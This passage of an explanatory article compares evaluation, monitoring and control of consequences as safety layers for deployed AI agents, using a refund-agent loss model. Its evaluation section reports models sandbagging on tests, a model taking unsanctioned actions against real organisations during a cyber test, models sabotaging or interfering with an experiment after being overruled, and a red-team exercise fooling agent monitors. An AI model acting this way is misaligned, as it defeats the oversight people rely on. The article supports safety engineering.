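# Evaluation, monitoring or control of consequences: which safety layer to build first for deployed AI

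## What evaluation, monitoring and control of consequences are

An organisation that deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system has three broad ways to keep it from doing harm. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing the system before release to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. In runtime monitoring, people or software watch the system in use for harmful behaviour. Control of consequences means limiting the effects the system's actions can have, and keeping the means to undo them, whatever the system tries to do.

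Evaluation, monitoring and control of consequences are each a safety layer, meaning a separate measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system and can work when other measures fail. Safety engineers call combining such layers defence in depth. Few organisations have the time and money to build every layer well at once, so most have to choose an order.

### Deployed systems, agents and tool calls

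The model is only one part of the AI system a company deploys. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines a model as a program, often learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models together with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. The system is deployed once real people use it or it handles real business.

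An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or moving money. Casper and Mindermann use the word a little more narrowly, for systems that also plan over several steps with little or no human oversight. A chatbot, by contrast, only produces text, which can still do harm if someone relies on it. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, cite the Air Canada assistant that made up a refund policy. A customer relied on it, and the airline was held responsible. An agent with a refund tool could issue a wrong refund itself, whether or not anyone believed what it said. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, add that an agent works in long sequences, so a small error early on can lead to a serious action later. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, points out that people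 may take hours or days to notice that something has gone wrong.

Agents act through tool calls. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model never runs anything itself. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a format for its inputs. A tool call is model output that names one of these tools and gives its inputs in that format. The developer's code reads the call, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

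A tool call is usually just text on the company's own machine until the company's code acts on it, so the company can check the call before it runs. The exceptions are a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. The developer usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

### One refund, from request to payment

An online shop might use an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent has three tools: one looks up a customer's record and orders, one pays a refund through a payment processor, and one passes the conversation to a member of staff. Nobody approves ordinary refunds by hand. A customer writes that a $60 pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund.

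1. The shop's software sends the message to the model, along with the list of tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call for the customer's record. The shop's code runs the lookup and returns the order, its price and its delivery date.
3. The model outputs a second call, which names the refund tool, the order and the sum of $60. No money has moved.
4. The shop's code takes this request and passes it to the payment processor.
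5. The processor takes $60 from the shop's balance and starts the refund.
6. The code returns the result to the model, which writes a reply to the customer.

Pre-deployment evaluation takes place in the weeks before launch. Testers run the agent through made-up conversations that include honest complaints, false complaints, and messages with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent (prompt injection). They count how often the agent requests a refund that the shop's policy forbids. They need to test the whole agent, including its tools. Casper and Mindermann warn that results may depend heavily on how developers set up the system around the model.

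Monitoring can happen at several steps. A blocking monitor judges an action before it runs and can stop it, so for a refund it sits between steps 3 and 4. An after-the-fact monitor reads records after the agent has acted. For example, a program might go through the day's refunds each night and flag customers with five broken headphones. OpenAI's software for building agents offers developers both kinds, as checks that run before a tool executes and can reject the call, and checks that run afterward.

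Control of consequences begins at step 4. The shop can write its refund code to refuse any sum above the price of the order, any second refund for the same order, or any payment that would take the day's total past a limit. Each of these is an action-level control, meaning a check or limit that applies to a single action before it takes effect, such as a permission, a spending cap or a required approval. The code applies these controls in the same way whether the model has made a mistake, been tricked or failed in a way nobody anticipated.

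The other half of this layer is the means to undo an action, and refunds are hard to undo. A shop usually can't cancel a refund while the customer waits for the money, although Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* gives 5 to 10 business days as the time a refund should take to arrive. According to HexDocs' *Stripe.Services.RefundService*, a copy of Stripe's technical reference, a business can cancel a refund only while it awaits some action by the customer, and only certain payment methods ever put a refund in that state. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes one unintended delay. If the shop's available balance is too small, Stripe holds a card refund as pending until new sales top up the balance. A shop that wants time to reverse its decision therefore has to add a delay itself, for instance by holding every refund request for an hour before step 5.

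The nightly monitor is also less effective because the shop cannot reverse the agent's payments, so late detection saves only the money that the agent has not yet paid out. Banks, by contrast, sometimes detect fraud only afterwards but still in time to reverse the transaction, as Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*.

### Three questions that separate the layers

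When does the layer act? What must its builders know about the model? What power does it have to stop harm?

| Layer | When it acts | What its builders must know about the model | Power to stop harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Before release | How to bring out the behaviour that matters in a test | None directly; people must delay, change or cancel the release |
| Runtime monitoring | While the agent works, or soon after | What harmful behaviour looks like in its outputs or records | A blocking monitor can stop what it flags; an after-the-fact monitor can only raise an alarm |
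| Control of consequences | At the action, or after it | Little; they must know the tools and what each can do | Holds harm within set limits, or reverses it |

Evaluation only produces knowledge. If the testers find that one false complaint in twenty succeeds and the shop launches anyway, the test has protected nobody. Manheim and Homewood make this point about red-teaming, in which people attack their own system to find its flaws. They argue that the findings prevent harm only if somebody then acts on them with a control.

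Monitoring requires less foresight than testing because it covers what the agent actually does with real customers, but developers still need some idea of what to look for. Casper and Mindermann list things a monitor can read, including the system's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, and the model's internal workings. They also list kinds of monitor, from simple filters to programs that flag anything unusual. Programs that flag anything unusual come closest to catching a failure that nobody predicted.

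The "little" in the table's bottom row needs a qualification. Ng and colleagues say that structural limits, such as isolated environments and minimal permissions, hold regardless of how the model behaves. Once set, they do, but someone has to choose them. Manheim and Homewood list gaps in the specification as one way such controls fail, and Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argues that constraints rely on people predicting failures, while monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. This objection is strong against narrow rules. For example, a rule against second refunds for the same order doesn't prevent refunds for orders that never existed. The objection is much weaker against a cap on the day's total refunds, which limits the money lost in either case. Even that cap wouldn't stop the model from sending a customer's address to a stranger, so the builders still need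 to predict which kinds of harm the tools make possible, though they can be much less specific about how the model might cause them.

### Alignment training, oversight and supervision

Alignment training changes a model so that it tends to behave as its makers intend. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model according to people's judgements of its answers. For the refund agent, such training makes an improper request at step 3 less likely. The three layers measure how often the agent makes such requests, or deal with them when they occur, without changing the model.

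Developers use both. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes safeguards at the training, deployment and post-deployment stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input and output filters and other monitors. It is also practical to treat training separately, because a shop that rents its model from a developer usually has little say in how the developer trains it but can run its own tests, read its own logs and write its own refund code.

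"Oversight" is harder to define because people in governance use it for several things. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by interrupting them and overriding or reversing their output. In the terms above, this combines monitoring and control of consequences, with a person in charge of both. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides human oversight of agents into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering. The first two are monitoring by people, while steering goes beyond monitoring.

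Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" as an umbrella term for control and oversight. Control is operational, happens before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or belongs to policy and management, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. These two categories don't match the three layers. Red-teaming before release and audits of old logs both count as oversight, while isolated environments and reinforcement learning from human feedback count as control. The division is sensible for a regulator who wants to know what a firm means by "human oversight", but it is less useful to someone with a budget, because it groups a test suite with a nightly audit even though they require different resources and fail for different reasons.

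"Control" on its own is also ambiguous. Casper and Mindermann use it to cover both monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. Control of consequences is narrower and means limiting or undoing effects.

### Hard cases

Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, reads every refund request and blocks those that look fraudulent. It does both monitoring and control. Writers categorize such filters differently. Casper and Mindermann treat a filter on a chatbot's replies as monitoring. Ng and colleagues list output filters under prevention, but their finer scheme puts output classification under detection. The classifier counts as a blocking monitor, and so as runtime monitoring, because its protection depends on judging each case. A fraudster with a good enough story gets past it, whereas a cap on the refund amount applies whatever the story.

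A check is blocking, though, only if the action waits for its result. OpenAI lets developers run some checks in parallel with the agent to save time. Even a fast parallel check is after-the-fact monitoring if its result arrives after the payment has gone through.

A required approval replaces the classifier with a person. OpenAI's version pauses the agent's run before a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, until someone approves or rejects it. This counts as an action-level control because, unlike in the classifier case, the action does not happen if nobody looks. The difference is small in practice, since a tired employee who approves everything gives no more protection than a classifier that misses everything. Casper and Mindermann report that AI companies name this approval fatigue as a weakness.

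A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's actions cannot affect anything outside. It can be part of evaluation or control of consequences, depending on how it is used. When testers give the refund agent a fake payment processor, the sandbox is part of the evaluation. It makes the test safe but doesn't protect customers after launch. When the same software restricts the live agent, it is control of consequences. If testers connect their "sandbox" to the real payment system, they have in effect deployed the agent, and they need monitoring and control of consequences from that moment.

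In a staged release, the shop opens the agent to one customer in a hundred before opening it to all. Casper and Mindermann recommend graduated rollout, on the model of clinical trials, for the mental-health effects of chatbots. A staged release combines control of consequences with monitoring. Limiting the number of customers is control, since it keeps the loss small even if nobody is watching, and whatever the shop learns during the trial comes from monitoring. The trial is not pre-deployment evaluation, because the customers and their refunds are real.

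Last, the shop may store every tool call the agent has made, in order, in a log that nobody reads. Casper and Mindermann distinguish auditability (someone could reconstruct the agent's actions) from legibility (people could understand them), and an unread log can have both. It lowers neither the chance nor the size of any harm, so it is not a safety layer. It becomes an after-the-fact monitor when a person or a program starts to read it, and even then, as Manheim and Homewood point out, only if the reader can recognise an error.

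## What it means for a layer to come first or to be the bottleneck

If a shop can't build all three layers at once, one of them has to come first. "First" can mean at least four things here:

- earliest in time, so that work on it starts before work on the others
- largest share of the budget
- required before the others can work
- most valuable if only one can exist

A layer can come first in time without coming first in spending. A shop might spend an afternoon setting a payment limit, then a year and most of its safety budget on monitoring.

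"Bottleneck" means, more narrowly, the layer where one more unit of effort would now reduce expected harm the most. Once someone builds the missing layer, a different layer becomes the bottleneck.

### How the senses get mixed up

Some disputes about which layer matters most are partly disputes between these senses. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which looks like any other email. The malicious part is the linked page or attachment, which the model never receives, so they would put the effort into email scanners and lists of bad web addresses. That is a claim about which layer should get the largest share of the budget. They also recommend red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers can newly do, so that others can build defences in response.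 This puts testing first in time, so supporters of evaluation and supporters of outside controls could both quote the essay accurately.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to blanket statements and argues that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or its surroundings. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that red-teaming or alignment training is useless, so the dispute seems to be mostly about how much emphasis each place should get, and smaller than the two titles suggest.

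Crawford, of the consultancy CGI Federal, advises government agencies to start with "comprehensive visibility", which means listing all their AI agents and each agent's permissions. This advice is about what to do first in time. *The factory gate fallacy*, a forum post by a cybersecurity practitioner, argues that safety work has to happen wherever organisations deploy AI, not only at the labs that build it. That argument is about where people in the field should work, and it doesn't establish what any one organisation should build next.

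Government guidance mixes the senses too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, ends by recommending that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and expand from there. It also calls monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", and recommends putting reversibility and containment of risk above efficiency until evaluation methods mature. Neither of these last two passages ranks the layers, though the first could be quoted in support of monitoring and the second in support of controlling consequences. Monitoring is a prerequisite for deploying the agent, not for the other layers, and containment is ranked above efficiency, not above monitoring.

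### A simple model of loss

Once people agree on the sense, they can still disagree about amounts. A small model helps with that:

expected loss per month = number of actions × rate of harmful attempts × share not stopped × loss per harmful act

Each layer reduces harm in a different way. Evaluation lowers the rate of harmful attempts, provided the shop fixes what the testers find. A blocking monitor lowers the share of those attempts that are not stopped. A payment cap lowers the loss per harmful act, or the share not stopped if it blocks the payment outright. A staged release lowers the number of actions.

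Here is the refund agent again, with invented figures throughout. It takes 100,000 actions a month, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful one loses $500. With no layers in place nothing stops them, so the shop loses 100 × $500 = $50,000 a month. It has one team, which can build one layer at a time:

| Layer | Share of loss removed | Months to build | Share removed per month of building |
|---|---|---|---|
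| Payment cap | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Evaluation | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| Monitoring | 80% | 4 | 20% |

The agent is already in use, so "evaluation" here means testing and fixing a new version before it replaces the current one. In the model, a layer does nothing until the team finishes it, and then it removes its share of the remaining loss.

Suppose the team builds the cap, then evaluation, then monitoring. The shop loses $50,000 in the first month, while the team builds the cap. It then loses $5,000 a month during the two months of work on evaluation and $2,500 a month during the four months of work on monitoring. The total over seven months is $70,000.

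In the reverse order, the shop loses $50,000 a month for the four months that monitoring takes, $10,000 a month for the two months that evaluation takes, and $5,000 in the one month that the cap takes, for a total of $225,000. The other four orders cost between $72,000 and $212,000. Once all three layers work, the shop loses $500 a month whatever the order, so the order only affects the loss before then.

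In this example the team builds the cap first. The cap is also the layer to keep if the team could have only one, because it alone leaves a loss of $5,000 a month, while monitoring alone leaves $10,000. But monitoring takes four of the seven months of work, so it gets the largest share of the budget even though the team builds it last. If the cap removed only 60% of the loss, the team should still build it first, but monitoring would then be the most valuable layer on its own.

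### The ordering rule

For a system already in use, the layer to build first is the one that removes the largest share of loss per month spent building it.

To see why, take any two layers, A and B, that come one after the other in the plan. Call the monthly loss when the team reaches them L. Layer A takes t_A months to build and leaves a share q_A of the loss, and layer B takes t_B months and leaves q_B. The loss while the team builds the pair is:

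- A then B: L × (t_A + q_A × t_B)
- B then A: L × (t_B + q_B × t_A)

Swapping the two changes nothing earlier in the plan. It changes nothing later either, because the loss after both is L × q_A × q_B in either order. So A should go first whenever t_A + q_A × t_B is smaller than t_B + q_B × t_A. Rearranged, that condition is:

(1 − q_A) / t_A > (1 − q_B) / t_B

Since 1 − q is the share a layer removes, each side is the share removed per month of building. Any plan that breaks the rule has two adjacent layers in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total. The team can keep swapping such pairs until none are left.

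The rule is an old one, applied here to safety layers. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) uses the same swapping argument to prove it for a chain of filters, such as fraud checks. In that version, the cost of running a filter replaces the months of building, and the chance that an item passes replaces the share of loss left. The paper links the rule to a scheduling rule that W. E. Smith published in 1956, and *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) already describes the filter version as well known.

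Paranjape and colleagues also compared the rule with two shortcuts in 500 simulated runs of 50 filters each, and neither shortcut ever beat it. Putting the filter that needs the fewest resources first was consistently somewhat worse, and putting the most selective filter first occasionally used a very large amount of resources. For safety layers, the second shortcut means building the strongest layer first, however long it takes.

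L cancels out of the comparison, so the shop can rank its layers without knowing how many harmful requests the agent makes or what each one costs. It does need L to decide whether a layer is worth building at all. It also needs to account for harms the model leaves out, such as a cap refusing legitimate refunds.

The rule handles prerequisites badly. Suppose nobody can write the cap until someone has listed the agent's tools and permissions, which takes half a month. The list removes no loss by itself, so the rule would put it last. We can fix this by counting the list together with the cap it makes possible. The two remove 90% of the loss in a month and a half, or 60% per month, so they still go first. This is a good reason to follow Crawford's advice to start with visibility, though it supports a short inventory better than a long monitoring project.

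Finding the best order for many tasks that depend on one another is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) therefore covers approximate methods for such cases in its chapter on Smith's rule, by Lawler, Queyranne, Schulz and Shmoys. Three layers have only six possible orders, so a shop can work out all of them.

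### If the agent is not yet released

Before release, the agent handles no real refunds, so it causes the shop no losses while the team builds the layers. If the shop waits to release the agent until all three layers are ready, the order in which they are built makes no difference to the harm, but the release is delayed by seven months.

When the launch date is fixed, the choice of layers depends on which ones the team can finish by then. If launch is three months away, the team can finish the cap and evaluation, and the agent starts with a loss of $2,500 a month. If launch is five months away, the cap and monitoring are the better pair because they reduce the starting loss to $1,000 a month. The team then leaves evaluation until after launch, even though the ordering rule puts it second.

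That calculation leaves out a benefit that evaluation has only before release. The shop might use the results to decide not to launch, or to launch without the refund tool. The results are most useful when the shop has little idea how often the agent misbehaves.

Harm before release isn't always zero, either. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* argues that AI can pose a serious risk even during development and testing, because a more capable system's effects are harder to contain within the test environment. For a refund agent connected to a fake payment processor, it's probably accurate enough to treat harm before release as zero.

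### If the layers fail together

The model multiplies together the share of losses that each layer lets through. This is correct only if each layer catches the same proportion of what the other layers miss as of what they catch. Suppose the testers looked only for large fraudulent refunds, all of which the cap refuses anyway. Once the cap is running, the remaining $5,000 a month in losses comes from small refunds, and evaluation removes none of it.

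Monitoring should then come second. The order of cap, monitoring, evaluation costs $72,000 over the seven months, while the previous best order now costs $80,000. With all three layers in place, the remaining loss is $1,000 a month, twice what the model predicted.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives a fictional example in which excessive access weakens two layers, permissions and monitoring. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Every action carries the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look normal and the company is slow to notice.

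Computer scientists have studied how to order overlapping measures under the name "pipelined set cover". *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020) describes a simple method that chooses, at each step, whatever covers the most still-uncovered weight per unit of cost. For the shop, this means recalculating the table after finishing each layer instead of relying on the initial ranking. The method doesn't always find the best order, but *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020) reports a proof that the result costs at most four times as much as the best one. That guarantee is loose, so the method is useful mainly to organisations with dozens of possible measures, which can't compare every order.

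### If one rare act costs $10 million

Now suppose that one action in 20 million exposes the shop's whole customer database, at a cost of $10 million. With 100,000 actions a month, the chance of a leak in any month is 1 in 200, so the expected loss is another $50,000 a month, as much as from all the bad refunds. Yet the shop has a 94% chance of getting through a year without a leak, so its own records would probably contain no sign of the danger.

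The payment cap does not reduce the risk of a leak, so it now removes only 45% of the total expected loss. A permission that lets the agent open only the record of the customer it is talking to might also take a month to build. If it removed 99% of the leak risk, it would remove 49.5% of the total expected loss and would narrowly go first. If the $10 million loss instead came from a fault that refunded every customer at once, a cap on the day's total payments would prevent that too, and the cap's lead would grow.

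Expected loss also understates the problem if $10 million would bankrupt the shop, because no number of good months makes up for that. The shop should then prefer a layer that rules out the worst case over one with a lower expected loss.

### If nobody can reverse the harm

The model adds up dollars as if the shop could recover in June what it lost in March. The shop can't undo the leak of a customer's address or restore deleted records that have no copy. In these cases, as with refunds already paid, an after-the-fact monitor can only limit further harm. Blocking monitors, permissions and required approvals keep their value. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that people approve high-impact actions before the agent carries them out.

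Irreversible harm also strengthens the case for switching the agent off while the team builds, an option the ordering rule leaves out. Pausing can be the better choice even for ordinary refunds. If the agent saves $30,000 a month in staff time, running it without any layers costs the shop $20,000 more than it saves. The shop should pause it for the month it takes to build the cap, then switch it back on.

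### If the figures are unknown

Real shops don't know most of these figures in advance, but they can check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the order. The original example leaves a lot of room for error. The cap still comes first as long as it removes more than 25% of the loss or, if the 90% is right, as long as it takes less than 3.6 months.

The order of evaluation and monitoring is much less certain. If evaluation removed 39% of the loss instead of 50%, monitoring should come before it. But with the original figures, building the two in the wrong order costs only $2,000. The closer two layers' ratios are, the less it costs to get their order wrong.

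This is less reassuring when an estimate could be very wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the results of current agent security evaluations can shift with small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". The figures can also change in response to a layer; for example, fraudsters who learn about a cap may switch to many small requests. Paranjape and colleagues assume fixed rates in their proof and leave adaptive cases to future work.

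Evaluation and monitoring have an advantage here because they produce evidence about the figures, and a cap produces little. Reading old refund requests might be the best way to spend the first week of the plan if it showed that most of the loss came from one kind of request.

### What older safety fields offer

Other industries have had to rank safety measures for decades. Factories use the hierarchy of controls, which the US public health agency sets out in the CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*. It has five levels, in order of preference:

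1. Elimination removes the hazard.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls keep it away from workers.
4. Administrative controls change how people work.
5. Personal protective equipment covers the worker.

The hierarchy ranks controls by general effectiveness, and the top three rank higher because they work without much human effort. For the refund agent, elimination would mean taking away the refund tool, and substitution might mean letting the agent issue only store credit that the shop can cancel. A cap in the code is an engineering control. A nightly review by staff is an administrative one, since it works only if they do it properly every night. The hierarchy therefore supports control of consequences as the most valuable layer if only one can exist. It doesn't rank evaluation, because the CDC treats evaluation as a way to check whether the controls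 work.

The hierarchy gives weaker support for building the strongest measure first. Suppose a redesign of the refund process would remove 99% of the loss but take a year. If the shop started with the redesign, it would lose $600,000 before finishing. If it spent a month on the cap and then began the redesign, it would lose $110,000 over the thirteen months. The CDC allows for this order by requiring employers to provide protective equipment, the lowest level of the hierarchy, while other controls are being developed. It also notes that elimination and substitution may be cheapest at the design stage and can be the hardest to add later, which is a reason to consider them before release.

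The best-known picture of layered safety is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each defence to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason advises limiting dangerous errors and, since that never fully works, building systems that tolerate errors and contain the damage. He also wants managers to work on several targets at once, from the individual to the whole institution. This is an argument against giving nearly all of the budget to one layer.

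Reason also argues that without detailed analysis of accidents and near misses, an organisation cannot find the conditions that repeatedly lead people into error. He believes the lack of such reporting contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster. This supports the view that monitoring is needed before other defences can improve, but it applies more to monitoring used to learn from records than to monitoring used to block actions.

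The Swiss cheese model doesn't show whether it is better to improve an existing layer or add another. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly in health care quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although both answers fit the model. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold more widely. Still, people who share the model can disagree about whether to spend money on fixing a weak test suite or adding a payment cap.

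Chemical plants use layers of protection analysis, a method much closer to the loss model. According to AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, analysts estimate how often something starts to go wrong and how likely each layer is to fail, often only to the nearest power of ten. They combine these estimates to calculate how often the accident would happen, then decide whether the plant needs another layer. A layer counts only if it works independently of the original fault and of the other layers.

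*LOPA* (King, 2015) gives an example in which three kinds of fault occur a combined 0.9 times a year. Three layers fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and another condition needed for the accident, such as ignition, is present half the time. Multiplying these gives 0.00045 accidents a year, or about one every 2,200 years. The company compares this rate with its target.

The method is mainly for determining whether the protection is enough, which the ordering rule doesn't cover. The same arithmetic can show which layer is most valuable if only one can exist. In King's example that is the automatic shutdown with the 0.05 failure rate, since accidents would be 20 times as frequent without it.

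King's main complaint is that people copy failure rates from a reference table without checking them. One team assumed that a high-temperature alarm would fail one time in ten. Operators were instructed to check some valves and the gas flow, but the instructions omitted shutting off the heat. The instructions also listed the consequences as small and commercial, although the scenario could kill up to 16 people. Operators had only a few minutes to act. King would have given the alarm no credit for reducing risk. Similarly, a monitor on an AI agent can't prevent anything unless there is a way to stop the agent in time.

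Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, which factory managers use, is a general theory of bottlenecks. Its steps are to find the constraint, get the most out of it, make everything else serve it, expand it, then look for the next one. *The Five Focusing Steps (POOGI)*, from the Theory of Constraints Institute, says that strengthening any link of a chain except the weakest wastes time and energy. This supports reading "first" as the largest share of the budget, at least until the constraint moves. A system can also have several constraints at once. *The Process Of Change*, from A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, notes that Goldratt's 1990 wording used the plural, and argues that a system usually contains several chains. For the shop, bad refunds and leaked records could be two chains with different weakest links.

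The comparison with a chain is seriously flawed here because a chain breaks when one link breaks, but harm gets past a set of layers only when they all fail. In the loss model, halving what any one layer lets through halves the total loss. If evaluation lets through 50% and the cap lets through 10%, cutting evaluation's share to 25% reduces the loss as much as cutting the cap's to 5%. The shop should choose whichever is cheaper, even if that means improving the stronger layer.

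The chain is a much better picture of a single layer. A monitor has to notice the harmful action, raise an alert, and get that alert to a person or program that can stop the action. If staff read the alerts the next morning, after the refunds have gone out, a more accurate monitor won't help much until the shop shortens that delay.

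## Evaluation before deployment and the case for building it first

The refund example assumes that evaluation removes half of the loss. A real evaluation might remove far more or far less, depending on how the testers run it and what the shop does with the results.

### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation usually has six steps. For the refund agent, they might go like this:

1. Threat: the shop names a harm it wants to avoid, such as refunds to customers who lie about broken goods.
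2. Task: testers write 300 conversations in which a made-up customer lies, and connect the agent to a fake payment processor.
3. Elicitation: the testers work to bring out the behaviour at its strongest. They let the customer argue, try again and send faked photographs, as a determined fraudster would.
4. Scoring: a program counts the conversations in which the fake processor received a forbidden payment.
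5. Threshold: the shop compares the count with a limit it set beforehand, say 3 out of 300.
6. Decision: if the count is above the limit, the shop fixes the agent and tests it again, launches it without the refund tool, or cancels the launch.

AI developers follow much the same steps for larger threats. One that OpenAI tracks is a model that greatly speeds up AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's description of one test, in which the model must find the cause of a failed research experiment from its code and logs. After this and other tests, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

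Elicitation is easy to get wrong, because a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Anthropic had this problem when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best frequency for one-off harmful actions. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company judged the model "under-elicited" to a degree that undermined its confidence in the result, and it had no other test to use.

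A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. The check works best if sandbagging shows up in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag with no mention of it there, but thezvi doubts that this will stay true of more capable models.

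For some tests, the developer turns safeguards off because a refusal would hide what the model can do. This can make the test itself dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one such case, a UK government test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

A model's failure rate can depend on what counts as failure, even when everybody agrees about what the model did. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each through a fictional research project in which the model objects to an experiment and the project lead overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so secretly, but in 13 runs it interfered without permission and told the team. Its failure rate is therefore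 0% if only secret sabotage counts and 65% if any unauthorised interference does.

The grader can be a weak point too. In that study, GPT-5.5 sorted the transcripts and was also one of the models tested. Anthropic now advises developers to check AI graders against human experts, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company also warns against using refusals as the only measure, because a model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score but fail to help people in a crisis.

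Thresholds are often vague. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked experts to complete difficult biology projects with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without a model. Their estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that this result didn't cross its next biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi says the decision seems right but complains that nobody outside the company can tell which number would have crossed the threshold. If a developer hasn't set that number in advance, it can always find a reason to say the latest result falls short.

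### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a system can do at its best. Tendency tests measure what it does when it has a choice, under conditions as close as possible to real use. Safeguard tests measure whether another protection holds up against an attacker or a misbehaving model.

The shop could test whether the agent can copy the whole customer database with its tools (capability), how often it pays refunds that the policy forbids (tendency), and whether a fraudster can get around the payment cap by splitting one large claim into twenty small ones (safeguards).

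A good result on a capability test is the most reassuring, because if the agent can't copy the database even with skilled testers helping it, its inclinations don't matter. If it can but never does in the tests, the shop has to assume that it will behave the same way with real customers. But capability tests go out of date the fastest, because the shop may switch to a stronger model or add a tool.

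Safeguard tests need someone to play the adversary. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, worked inside Anthropic for several weeks. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors on Anthropic's own agents with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors as the researcher did.

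### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose the testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

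| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this leaves room for, at a million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be much lower. Still, a bad system can easily pass. At one harmful attempt per 1,000 actions, the refund agent would complete 300 trials without a failure about three times in four, and 3,000 trials about one time in twenty.

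Evaluation before deployment is impractical for rare disasters. To show that the agent leaks the customer database in fewer than 1 in 20 million actions, the shop would need 60 million trials without a leak, equal to 50 years of its normal traffic. Even at one cent a trial, this would cost $600,000, while the permission that limits the agent to one customer's record takes a month to build.

The arithmetic also applies to published results. In the sabotage test by Lynch and colleagues, ten of the models showed no secret sabotage in a combined 200 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on their average rate. But each model had only 20 runs, so any one of them could have a rate of up to about 14% in that scenario. The researchers say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

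The trials also have to be independent. If the testers write 30 conversations and run each one 100 times, they have 3,000 trials but only 30 situations. If failure depends mostly on the situation, the bound is closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 1,000.

Testers can learn more from a small number of trials by focusing on the cases where the agent is most likely to fail. Suppose only 1 conversation in 100 involves a dishonest customer, and the agent never pays a wrong refund to an honest one. Then 3,000 trials with dishonest customers and no wrong refunds bound the overall failure rate at 1 in 100,000. This tighter bound relies on the assumption that the agent never fails with honest customers, which the trials didn't test.

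### Forecasting failures that the test never produced

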